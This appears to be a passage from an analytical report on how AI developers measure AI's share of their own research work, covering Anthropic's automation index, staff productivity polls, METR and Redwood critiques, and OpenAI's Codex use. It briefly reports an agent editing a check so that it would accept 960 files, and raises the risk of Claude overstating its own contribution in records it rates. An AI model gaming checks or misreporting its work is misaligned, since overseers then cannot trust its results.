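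The measure uses real tasks at a working laboratory, which makes it more relevant than most benchmarks. Its weak point is the judge, which has only the record of the session and so can miss a mistake that the engineer missed. If Dana had not noticed that her agent had edited the check to accept 960 files, the judge could have counted the session as a success. People may also read an agent's work less carefully as they come to trust it, and so correct it less often even if it makes just as many mistakes.

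Staff also decide which tasks Claude gets. If they learn what it is good at and give it more of those tasks, the success rate rises without any improvement in the model. If they respond to a better model by giving it harder problems, as they did in 2025, the rate understates the improvement. Sorting tasks by difficulty reduces both effects, although "open-ended" is a broad category. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term, but they seem unlikely to account for 50 points on their own.

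Anthropic uses staff opinion to judge whether Claude's code is good enough for others to build on. Many employees thought the code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed. The company expects it to be better than human code within a year.

### Bugs that automated review would have caught

Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, to see how useful its automated code reviewer is. It found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer would have added to human checking.

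Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged. A reviewer that flagged every change would catch every bug but be useless, because engineers would have to investigate every flag or start ignoring them.

The choice of bugs may also make the reviewer look better than it is. Cat Wu's team keeps a collection of changes that caused incidents and tests the reviewer on them. If some of the incidents in the analysis came from that collection, the result partly measures how well Anthropic had already taught the reviewer to catch them. It would then show the internal feedback loop working, but it would be a poor guide to how many new bugs the reviewer will catch. Automated reviewers, among other checks, missed the bug that kept deleting Claude Code's old reasoning in March 2026.

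More code also means more chances to make mistakes. If Anthropic merges eight times as many lines with the same number of faults per line, and the reviewer removes a third of those faults, more than five times as many get through as before. To keep the number of incidents steady, Claude's code would need far fewer faults per line, or people would have to catch far more of them, and human review is already a bottleneck at the company.

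### A speed test for training code

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as a research engineer would. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

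If the original code took an hour to run, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes, the person's 15 minutes, and Mythos Preview's just over one minute. Someone who runs the code once a day would barely notice the last improvement, but someone testing hundreds of variants could run about 13 times as many in the same time as with the person's version.

Anthropic cautions against expecting similar speedups in its real training runs. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and a company that spends heavily on computing has presumably removed most of the obvious inefficiencies from its own code. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative because they all start from the same code.

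The comparison with people is less complete. Anthropic gives a person four to eight hours to reach a modest target, but doesn't say how far the same person would get in a month, how long the models worked, or how much computing power they used. Even with reasonable allowances for these gaps, the change from 3 to 52 is large, and it is strong evidence that Claude has become much better at improving code when a computer can score every attempt.

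This is also the kind of skill models should acquire early if the argument about the internal feedback loop is right. But Anthropic could have trained for it on tasks from staff sessions or on tasks it paid people to write, and the test can't show which.

### A test of research judgement

In the other repeated test, models suggest the next step at 129 moments where an Anthropic researcher took a detour, and another Claude judges whether the model or the researcher chose better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

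With only 129 moments, chance could shift either result by eight or nine percentage points. The 13-point improvement is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger. This is much weaker evidence of progress than the speed test.

Claude won 64% of these comparisons, where the researcher was going wrong, but the models won only about 20% at the 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well. The 64% therefore doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher than the staff. Suppose every moment in a research project belonged to one of these two types. By a rough calculation, the researcher would have to be going wrong at 68% or more of them for Claude to have the better suggestion more than half the time, and few projects can go wrong that often.

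Claude could still be a valuable adviser if researchers knew when to listen to it, but when a detour begins, neither the researcher nor Claude has identified it as one. A researcher who always followed Claude's advice would avoid some detours but abandon many good ideas. The test would be more useful if it also measured whether a model can distinguish detours from good ideas at the time.

Another problem is that the judge's verdict compares the known result of the researcher's choice with a guess about how the model's suggestion would have turned out. Nobody carried out the suggestion, and it might have failed for reasons that only became clear once someone tried it. The 127 strong moments do show that the judge doesn't simply favor whatever Claude proposes.

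Anthropic thinks these next-step decisions matter because research consists largely of them. In its view, ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a model that keeps improving on both tests could eventually do most of the work that moves AI forward. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding whether the project is worth a month of computing time, and Anthropic has no comparable test for the larger decision. In one project it describes, agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

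Neither test shows why the models improved. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic doesn't separate the contribution of AI helping to build AI from the effects of more computing power, more data and human-led research. The next-step test comes from records of Anthropic's own staff at work, which shows that the company can turn those records into a test. It doesn't show whether the company also trained Mythos Preview on similar records.

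### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which is meant to cover all of its AI R&D, including work other than coding. The index measures what share of that work has reached each level of Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. It appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power.

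IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled its work records from July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents, and extracted about 15,000 model development tasks. It arranged these in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude assigned the levels of AI involvement.

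The table shows the results for August 2026. The share at AL3 is Anthropic's published figure for AL3 and above minus its published figure for AL4.

| Level | What AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up or polishing text | Work as they would without it | (included above) |
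| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Lead the work and review everything | (included above) |
| AL3 | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and combine the pieces | About 64% to 74% |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the result | 26% |
| AL5 | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing | None |

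In February 2026, less than 1% of the work was at AL4, and by August none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a person.

The most common arrangement at Anthropic in August was therefore AL3, in which people still make the decisions. This fits the other figures, because Claude can write most of the merged code at either AL3 or AL4. The level depends not on who writes the code but on how closely someone directs the work.

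The underlying change may have been more gradual than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. For example, an engineer in February might monitor a training run by asking Claude for one check at a time and deciding what to do about each result. By August, she might have Claude look after the run overnight, then approve its repairs herself in the morning. This moves the task from AL3 to AL4, and the reason might simply be that Claude now makes somewhat fewer mistakes. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could move a large share of them to that level. The index could later stall for the same reason, once only the harder tasks remain below AL4.

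The meaning of 26% also depends on how much each task counts. In one week, a team might repair nine crashed jobs and make one decision about the design of the next model. If Claude leads all nine repairs, it leads 90% of the tasks. But if the decision takes four of the team's five working days, Claude leads only 20% of the work by time. If only the decision affects how good the model is, Claude's share by importance is smaller still.

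An index based on written records is likely to contain too much work like repairs, which leave messages, code and test results behind, and too little work like setting a project's direction, which two people may do over lunch and record in one line. A list of tasks from July 2026 may also include much work that Anthropic's staff took on only because agents had made it easy. In the 2025 survey, such work made up 27% of what people did with Claude. If Claude leads a task that nobody used to do, the share at AL4 rises even though no one has handed over any of their old work.

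According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work is risky. Claude might overstate its own contribution, particularly if agents wrote some of the records and exaggerated their part in the work. A constant bias of this kind would distort the level of the index more than its trend. Anthropic could measure any such bias by having the engineers who did the work rate a few hundred of the tasks and comparing their ratings with Claude's. Epoch AI's original ratings couldn't be used for this because they cover Epoch AI's own list of tasks, not Anthropic's.

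"Supervise" can mean very different amounts of attention. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, far more than its staff could watch step by step. One automated monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, and another passes around 50 cases a week to human reviewers. These monitors check for dangerous actions, and judging whether an experiment was well designed is still up to whoever asked for it. At AL4, that person might read the results closely or merely approve them, and both count the same in the index.

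The levels also don't measure speed, since a task can move from AL3 to AL4 without taking any less time. The index is a better measure of Anthropic's progress towards recursive self-improvement than of how fast its research is going. It is the company's most complete figure for that progress because it includes planning and analysis as well as code.

Anthropic intends to publish the index regularly. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company thinks other developers could reproduce the index, with third parties validating the results. Comparing companies would still be difficult because each would draw up its own list of tasks and probably use its own model to rate them.

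Anthropic gave METR, an outside organisation, access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

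## The claim of a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic

The R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work Claude does, but not how much more Anthropic's staff achieve with its help. The company has asked staff to estimate that themselves. In March 2026, 130 people from its research teams answered a poll, and the median respondent thought they were producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model. In the August 2025 study, staff reported an average gain of 50%.

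### A quick poll on Slack

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes the poll's wording. Anthropic asked on Slack how much AI systems had sped up people's output over the past week, compared with having no access to models. It said a quick estimate was fine and asked anyone who hadn't made real use of Mythos Preview to skip the question. Everyone else picked the closest of eight answers: 1x (no gain), 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, and 20x or more.

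The question came with an example explaining that 1.25x meant producing 25% more on the team's core projects, the ones it would have worked on with or without AI. This restriction was sensible because staff also use Claude for work that nobody would have done otherwise, as the 2025 survey showed, and counting that work can inflate the gain. But the question itself asked about output in general, so respondents in a hurry may have missed the restriction.

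None of the eight answer options is 4x. Anthropic's system cards give the figure as a geometric mean, which for two answers is the square root of their product, but Anthropic calls it the median in its June report. The median of 130 responses could be 4x if exactly 65 people had chosen 3x or less and the other 65 had chosen 5x or more, but it seems more likely that the company used "median" loosely.

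A geometric mean can also hide wide disagreement. Answers of 3x and 5x have a geometric mean of 3.9x, and so do answers of 1.5x and 10x. Anthropic says that the answers varied widely. It also says that people chose whether to take part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. People who had barely used the model were told to skip the question, and they had presumably gained least from it.

Anthropic is very unsure of the figure and doesn't put much weight on it, though it considers the poll somewhat useful for following changes over time. It doesn't expect snap answers to such a question to be reliable, partly because many people have moved to different kinds of work since the models were weaker and no longer clearly remember doing their present job without AI. In June it added that the true gain in March was probably "somewhat lower" than 4x. It still found the overall claim plausible, and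 said that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

### Four meanings of uplift

"Four times as productive" can mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 critique from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes four notions of uplift.

A hypothetical team shows how much the hours saved by AI can differ from the value it adds. Ten researchers each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours. With Claude's help, they spend 200 of those hours coding and running experiments, which would have taken 600 hours without AI. They spend another 120 hours on meetings, planning and interpreting results, where AI makes no difference. They spend the last 80 hours on dashboards and demos that would have taken 880 hours by hand, so nobody used to make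 them. The team thinks the dashboards and demos are worth about as much as 80 hours of its ordinary work without AI.

| Notion of uplift | Question | Answer for this team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to achieve as much? | 2x |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many people with the same skills would it take, without AI? | 2.5x |
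| Acceleration of current work | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 4x |
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the work, for example of the code, did AI produce? | 90% |

The team would need 600 + 120 + 880 = 1,600 hours to repeat the whole week by hand, including the dashboards, which is four times the hours it worked. But without AI it wouldn't make the dashboards and would only have to match their value, which brings the total down to 600 + 120 + 80 = 800 hours. The same ten people could fit that into one week if they did everything twice as fast, including thinking and meetings.

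Hiring is a less efficient way to get the same result, because a bigger team needs more coordination. If the enlarged team loses a fifth of its time to coordination, it needs 25 people to get 800 useful hours. A parallel acceleration of 4x is therefore worth less than a serial acceleration of 4x. The 90% is an assumption about who wrote the code, and can't be converted into any of the other figures. It doesn't imply a tenfold gain, because the researchers still spent half their week directing the experiments that the code was for.

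The Slack question doesn't exactly match any row of the table, and members of this team could honestly give different answers to it. The team's core projects took 320 hours and would have taken 720 without AI, so a careful member would calculate 2.25x and choose 2x. A colleague who overlooked the restriction to core projects would estimate 4x and have to choose between 3x and 5x. Someone who had spent the whole week on dashboards might choose 10x.

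### From faster staff to faster progress

Redwood Research's critique takes the claim in its strongest sense, as a 4x serial labour acceleration. This would mean that Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast. The critique considers this very unlikely. It guesses, with low confidence and partly from conversations with Anthropic employees, that the true factor is about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It also suggests that others who have considered the question in some detail put the factor closer to 1.5 than to 4.

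A true fourfold gain would cut the author's median estimate for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", a milestone in the automation of software work, from four years away to about 1.3. Most of that change would come from learning that current models are further along than the author had thought, not from the extra speed.

To convert labour acceleration into the pace of research, the author uses a simple formula:

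R&D speed = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is the serial labour acceleration and *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. The exponents add up to 1, so if people work twice as fast and have twice the computing power, research goes twice as fast. If only the people speed up, they have more ideas and more finished code, but they can't run more large experiments. With *C* fixed at 1, a fourfold labour acceleration speeds up research by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.14.

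AI progress speeds up less than R&D does, because models also improve when developers train them with more computing power. The author attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms, which R&D produces, and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. If R&D goes 2.15 times as fast, overall progress goes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. With the author's own guess of 1.55 for labour, R&D goes about 1.27 times as fast and progress about 1.2 times.

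The constants are guesses too. *AI 2027* attributed only half of progress to algorithms, and on that assumption a fourfold labour acceleration would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent on labour matters more. The author considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the exponent on computing power making up the rest, and the results vary as follows:

| Exponent on labour | Progress if labour is 1.55x | Progress if labour is 4x | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
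| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.1x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.2x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 1.2x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

If the true labour acceleration is around 1.55, progress speeds up by a quarter at most, so the exponent hardly matters. If it is 4, progress could be a third faster or twice as fast, depending on the exponent. The poll result therefore matters even though nobody knows the exponent.

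The formula also assumes that everyone at Anthropic sped up equally. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected, along the lines of Amdahl's law, that many employees could be four times as fast without the company moving much faster. The author agreed in principle but doubted that this was the main reason for the gap between 4x and 1.55x. Another commenter pointed out that a company can move people and money to new bottlenecks. That takes time, so the objection should be strongest just after a new model arrives, which is when Anthropic took its poll.

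In a podcast interview released on 13 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20%, up from 5% six months earlier. Sixteen employees had given much higher estimates in an internal survey about Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model Anthropic had described publicly. Their estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

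Amodei and the staff may have meant different things. If he meant overall AI progress, his estimate implies a labour acceleration of about 1.45 to 1.6 times by Redwood Research's formula. A true doubling of labour would have made progress about 30% faster. In that case he was discounting the staff's estimates, but not dramatically. If he meant the staff's own productivity, he thought their estimates were several times too high.

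The Opus 4.6 survey also gives some idea of the trend. Its mean gain was 152%, or about 2.5 times the output without AI, and going from 2.5x to 4x would be a rise of 59%. But the 2.5x is an arithmetic mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the 4x is a geometric mean, and the two surveys differed in size. Anthropic wanted respondents to the Slack poll to rate Opus 4.6 as well, which would allow a better comparison because the same people would be rating both models, but the system card gives a figure only for Mythos Preview.

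### Would doubling progress take forty times the labour?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling, caused by automating AI R&D. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore estimated how much a fourfold productivity gain sped up progress. It put the speedup at less than twofold, and estimated that a doubling would take a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed, or about 40x. Anthropic uses other evidence to examine whether progress has in fact doubled.

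Redwood Research's author was very sceptical of Anthropic's figure of 40x for the labour acceleration needed to double progress. In Redwood Research's formula, 5.3x is enough with the middle exponent. An acceleration of 40x would make progress more than five times as fast. The author believes that the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would put the requirement at about 8x. If the fourfold gain is real, it takes Anthropic most of the way to Redwood Research's threshold but leaves it far below 40x.

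Part of the disagreement could be about the exponent on labour. For 40x labour to exactly double the pace of progress, the exponent would have to be about 0.19, just below the range that the critique treats as plausible. Anthropic would then believe that computing power limits research more tightly than the critique assumes, and a true fourfold labour acceleration would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic does say that computing power is a key ingredient, because researchers have to test promising ideas at large scale before they can rely on them.

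The result also depends on the form of the equation. Redwood Research's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each doubling of labour speed multiplies output by the same factor. In some alternative models, each doubling helps less than the last, until a shortage of computing power almost stops further gains. The author prefers the Cobb-Douglas form but trusts it only for increases of less than about 30x, which excludes the 40x increase.

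Anthropic also expects each further advance to take more research effort than the last. This is one reason it thinks that doubling staff productivity falls well short of doubling progress. Redwood Research's formula leaves out these diminishing returns because it describes how fast research goes at a given moment. The two estimates could therefore differ partly because they refer to different periods.

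The critique suggests a fourth explanation, which is that Anthropic was referring to the poll answers rather than to labour. Staff might be answering 40x by the time progress doubled, even if their true acceleration were far lower. If the true factor in March was 1.55 rather than 4, ten times that is 15.5, and the formula gives a doubling at 15.5x with an exponent of about 0.33, which is within the plausible range. If so, the two sides might agree about research and disagree only about how to describe it.

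The critic asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it privately. The Opus 4.7 system card, published soon afterwards, included the poll's wording and more explanation of the threshold, and the critic thanked the company for it. The card omitted the calculation behind the tenfold estimate. Anthropic knows better than any outsider how often its researchers have to wait for chips, so its view that computing power is the tighter limit deserves some weight. But the company's safety obligations depend on the answer, and an estimate that outsiders can't check is a weak basis for ruling out a doubling.

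### How wrong developers were in 2025

The main reason to doubt self-reported gains is a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had cut their time by about a fifth, overestimating the time saved by 40 percentage points on average.

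That result comes from the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence of how fast people are with today's models. The error in the developers' own estimates may persist with newer models. It gives a rough way to discount Anthropic's 4x, although the discount depends on how the error is calculated. Someone who reports a fourfold gain believes that their work takes 25% of the time it would take without AI. If they are wrong by 40 percentage points, the true share is 65% and the true gain is only about 1.5x. The trial can also be read as showing that tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed. Multiplying 25% by 1.5 gives a share of 38% and a gain of about 2.7x.

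In Redwood Research's formula, with the middle exponent, the labour acceleration of 1.5x from one discount makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, and the 2.7x from the other makes it about 1.5 times as fast. Neither discount is well supported, since 16 open-source developers with older tools may have misjudged their work in ways that Anthropic's researchers don't.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but ran into a problem. Its February update (METR, 2026) covers an experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before, and more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

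For comparison with the poll, a fourfold speedup would mean 75% less time. A saving of 18% is a speedup of about 1.2x, and even the most favourable end of the interval for the returning developers is about 1.6x. But METR considers its estimates unreliable and probably too low.

The trial had become unpleasant for the developers whose participation was most useful. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

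Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most can greatly lower the measured gain. A developer might have eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and four and a half with AI, plus two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the first eight, METR measures a saving of 10%. Over all ten, AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 40, which doubles her speed. METR thinks this kind of selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI and the ones who most resemble Anthropic's staff.

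There were also problems with the measurements. Some developers did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so the times weren't fully comparable. Developers who started an agent and then turned to something else found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models do speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest. But the February update calls the data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown.

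METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials that assign fixed tasks, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Each would reduce selection bias but make the trial less like ordinary work, and the third would probably lead to more refusals.

For now, researchers can instead estimate time savings from records of agent sessions. In January 2026 a METR researcher did this for tasks that seven of the organisation's technical staff had done with Claude Code. The estimates in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) range from about 1.5x to 13x. The researcher treats them as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. The estimates cover only tasks for which people had chosen to use the agent, and a person's value doesn't rise in proportion to their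 speed on such tasks.

### What 349 technical workers reported

METR (2026) has also tried to improve the questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much longer their work would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more useful their work was with AI to them, their team or their managers (value). The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked three versions of the value question, and the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x.

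In one version of the question, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, which is close to serial labour acceleration. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, the team would have to hire, which is close to parallel labour acceleration. METR expected higher answers to this second version because copies have to coordinate, but didn't clearly find them. Answers to a third version, about the fraction of the value, should have closely matched the answers in months but differed noticeably. People seem to have a general sense that AI helps them a good deal, and to turn it into a number that depends on how the question is worded.

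When people use AI for tasks that matter little, their speed increases more than the value of their work. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of her week making a small website with AI. If the website would have taken 30 times as long by hand and AI doesn't affect the rest of her week, her speed gain is 0.9 + 3 = 3.9x, almost the same as Anthropic's figure. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value in its survey wasn't larger.

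METR suspects that Anthropic's staff also make this mistake, by estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI instead of considering the tasks they would have chosen without it. The restriction to core projects should have prevented some of this among staff who read the Slack example carefully. If it didn't, and the 4x measures speed, the gain in value could be much smaller. Scaling the 4x down in the proportions that METR found, from 3x to between 1.4x and 2x, gives roughly 1.9x to 2.7x. This calculation is also crude, and it corrects only for staff reporting speed instead of value, not for their tendency to overestimate the gain.

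The 349 respondents aren't a representative sample. METR found many of them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. About 70% were paid an average of $200. Anthropic hadn't released Mythos Preview to the public, so most respondents outside the company presumably didn't have it, and their answers don't directly contradict a higher figure from inside Anthropic.

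METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have corrected for the overestimates they knew about from the 2025 trial, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. METR weakly favours the first explanation. It also examined the seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could look at published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. Another respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as ten times the value.

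The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which suggests that respondents sincerely believe it helps them. METR treats this as weak evidence because employees don't receive the value of their own extra work, and because it had Claude estimate many of the salaries.

### How a company can steer its own survey

A survey can also err in the opposite direction. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating R&D, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

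The survey form contained several hints about the expected answer, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It stated at the top that Anthropic would use the survey in deciding whether to rule out ASL-4, a stricter level of its safety rules. The table with the central question was labelled as a list of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. That answer is therefore weak evidence that a risk is very low.

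Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers were reassuring. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. Still, following up only on the higher answers could only lower the result.

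One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short, explaining that they had clearly been answering a different question. In its original review, METR listed this as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR dropped the point from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the reviews but allowed both without redactions.

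METR still agreed with the company's conclusion. By the time of the review, Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months, METR had tested it, and there were no credible reports of it automating an important field of research. METR thought the survey itself provided little evidence either way, and recommended using a larger sample, wording the questions neutrally, and letting respondents answer with any percentage.

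Anthropic asked 18 employees similar questions about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the employees, as they had the previous time, but it didn't do so. A tool can help a person a great deal without being able to do their job, so these results are compatible with the fourfold poll, but they make it harder to believe that most of the staff's work had become four times faster. Employees said the model's weaknesses included checking results, following instructions and managing ambiguous week-long projects, all of which take up a researcher's time.

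METR advises AI companies to put such questions to managers or to people who study productivity, since they have to decide whether the tools are worth their cost. Redwood Research's author would prefer employees who understand exactly what each notion of uplift means, even if they aren't typical of the staff. Managers probably have a better view of which work mattered but see less of the time people spend correcting an agent's mistakes.

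In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but it was smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. In other cases, reconstructing the full sequence of events made it unclear who deserved the credit. The company looked only at positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that staff had underrated.

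## OpenAI's researchers and their coding agents

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model, released on 5 February, as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the models OpenAI trains for it share its name. While GPT‑5.3‑Codex was still in training, staff used early versions to improve the training of later ones and to prepare their release. In September, OpenAI published figures on how its whole research organisation uses agents.

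### Early versions at work on later ones

Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. It tracked patterns throughout training, analysed how well the model worked with people, and proposed fixes. It also built applications that showed researchers how the new model's behaviour differed from that of older models.

Engineers used Codex to adapt the harness, the software around the model. When users ran into strange faults, Codex helped find errors in how the harness assembled the model's input. It also helped explain why the system rarely reused work from earlier parts of a conversation. After the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the number of chips serving customers as traffic rose and fell.

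One researcher wanted to know how much more the new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, got done each time a user wrote to it. The model wrote simple text searches to count clarifying questions, pleased and displeased replies, and signs of progress. It ran them over all the session logs from the test period and reported that it made more progress per turn and asked fewer questions. This method is quick, but the model under study designed the measures. A search for angry words misses users who give up without complaining, and a model that asks fewer questions may be guessing more often. Someone would have to read a sample of the sessions to check for these problems.

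People designed the training run, and OpenAI doesn't credit the model with the training method or the choice of data, so "creating itself" is too strong a phrase for this list. OpenAI also doesn't estimate how much time the model saved. It often writes only "Codex", which makes it hard to separate the new model's work from that of its predecessors. Still, debugging can be very valuable. In Dana's case, an unnoticed fault spoiled a whole training run.

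The model's test results don't show how much this help mattered either. It scored 77.3% on a test of work in a terminal, up from 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 56.8% on a test of software engineering, up from 56.4%. OpenAI also credits research projects that had lasted months or years, and the scores don't separate their effect from that of the help.

### A slow start inside the company

According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), ChatGPT remained the usual AI tool inside the company for the first few months after Codex's public release. Until August 2025, Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The average engineer did not move most of their use to Codex until December. At Anthropic, by contrast, half the engineers were using Claude Code within five days. Evidently, people do not adopt a tool early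 just because their company makes it; it also has to be good enough for their work.

By June 2026 Codex accounted for more than 85% of the average OpenAI employee's output tokens and 99.8% of all output tokens the staff generated in a week. The two figures differ because heavy users dominate the total. Suppose an engineer generates 990,000 tokens with Codex and 1,000 with ChatGPT, while a recruiter generates 7,000 and 3,000. The average of their Codex shares is 85%, but Codex produced more than 99% of their combined tokens. The shift in tokens also exaggerates how much work has moved to Codex, because agents write much more than chatbots during a job, issuing commands and reading the results many times.

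Use grew fastest in the research department, where the median active user generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. Researchers may have found more for agents to do than engineers did, or they may simply have started later. Someone who goes from making one short request a day to running several agents all afternoon can generate 56 times as many tokens without getting nearly 56 times as much done.

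### Six hundred dollars a day

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published a snapshot of its research organisation. It found that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that would be more than $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for the one at the 90th percentile.

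Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, treats the amounts as computing costs, but OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than the price it charges customers. The amounts still show that OpenAI is willing to give its staff's agents a good deal of computing power. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure builders, so the median user may not design experiments.

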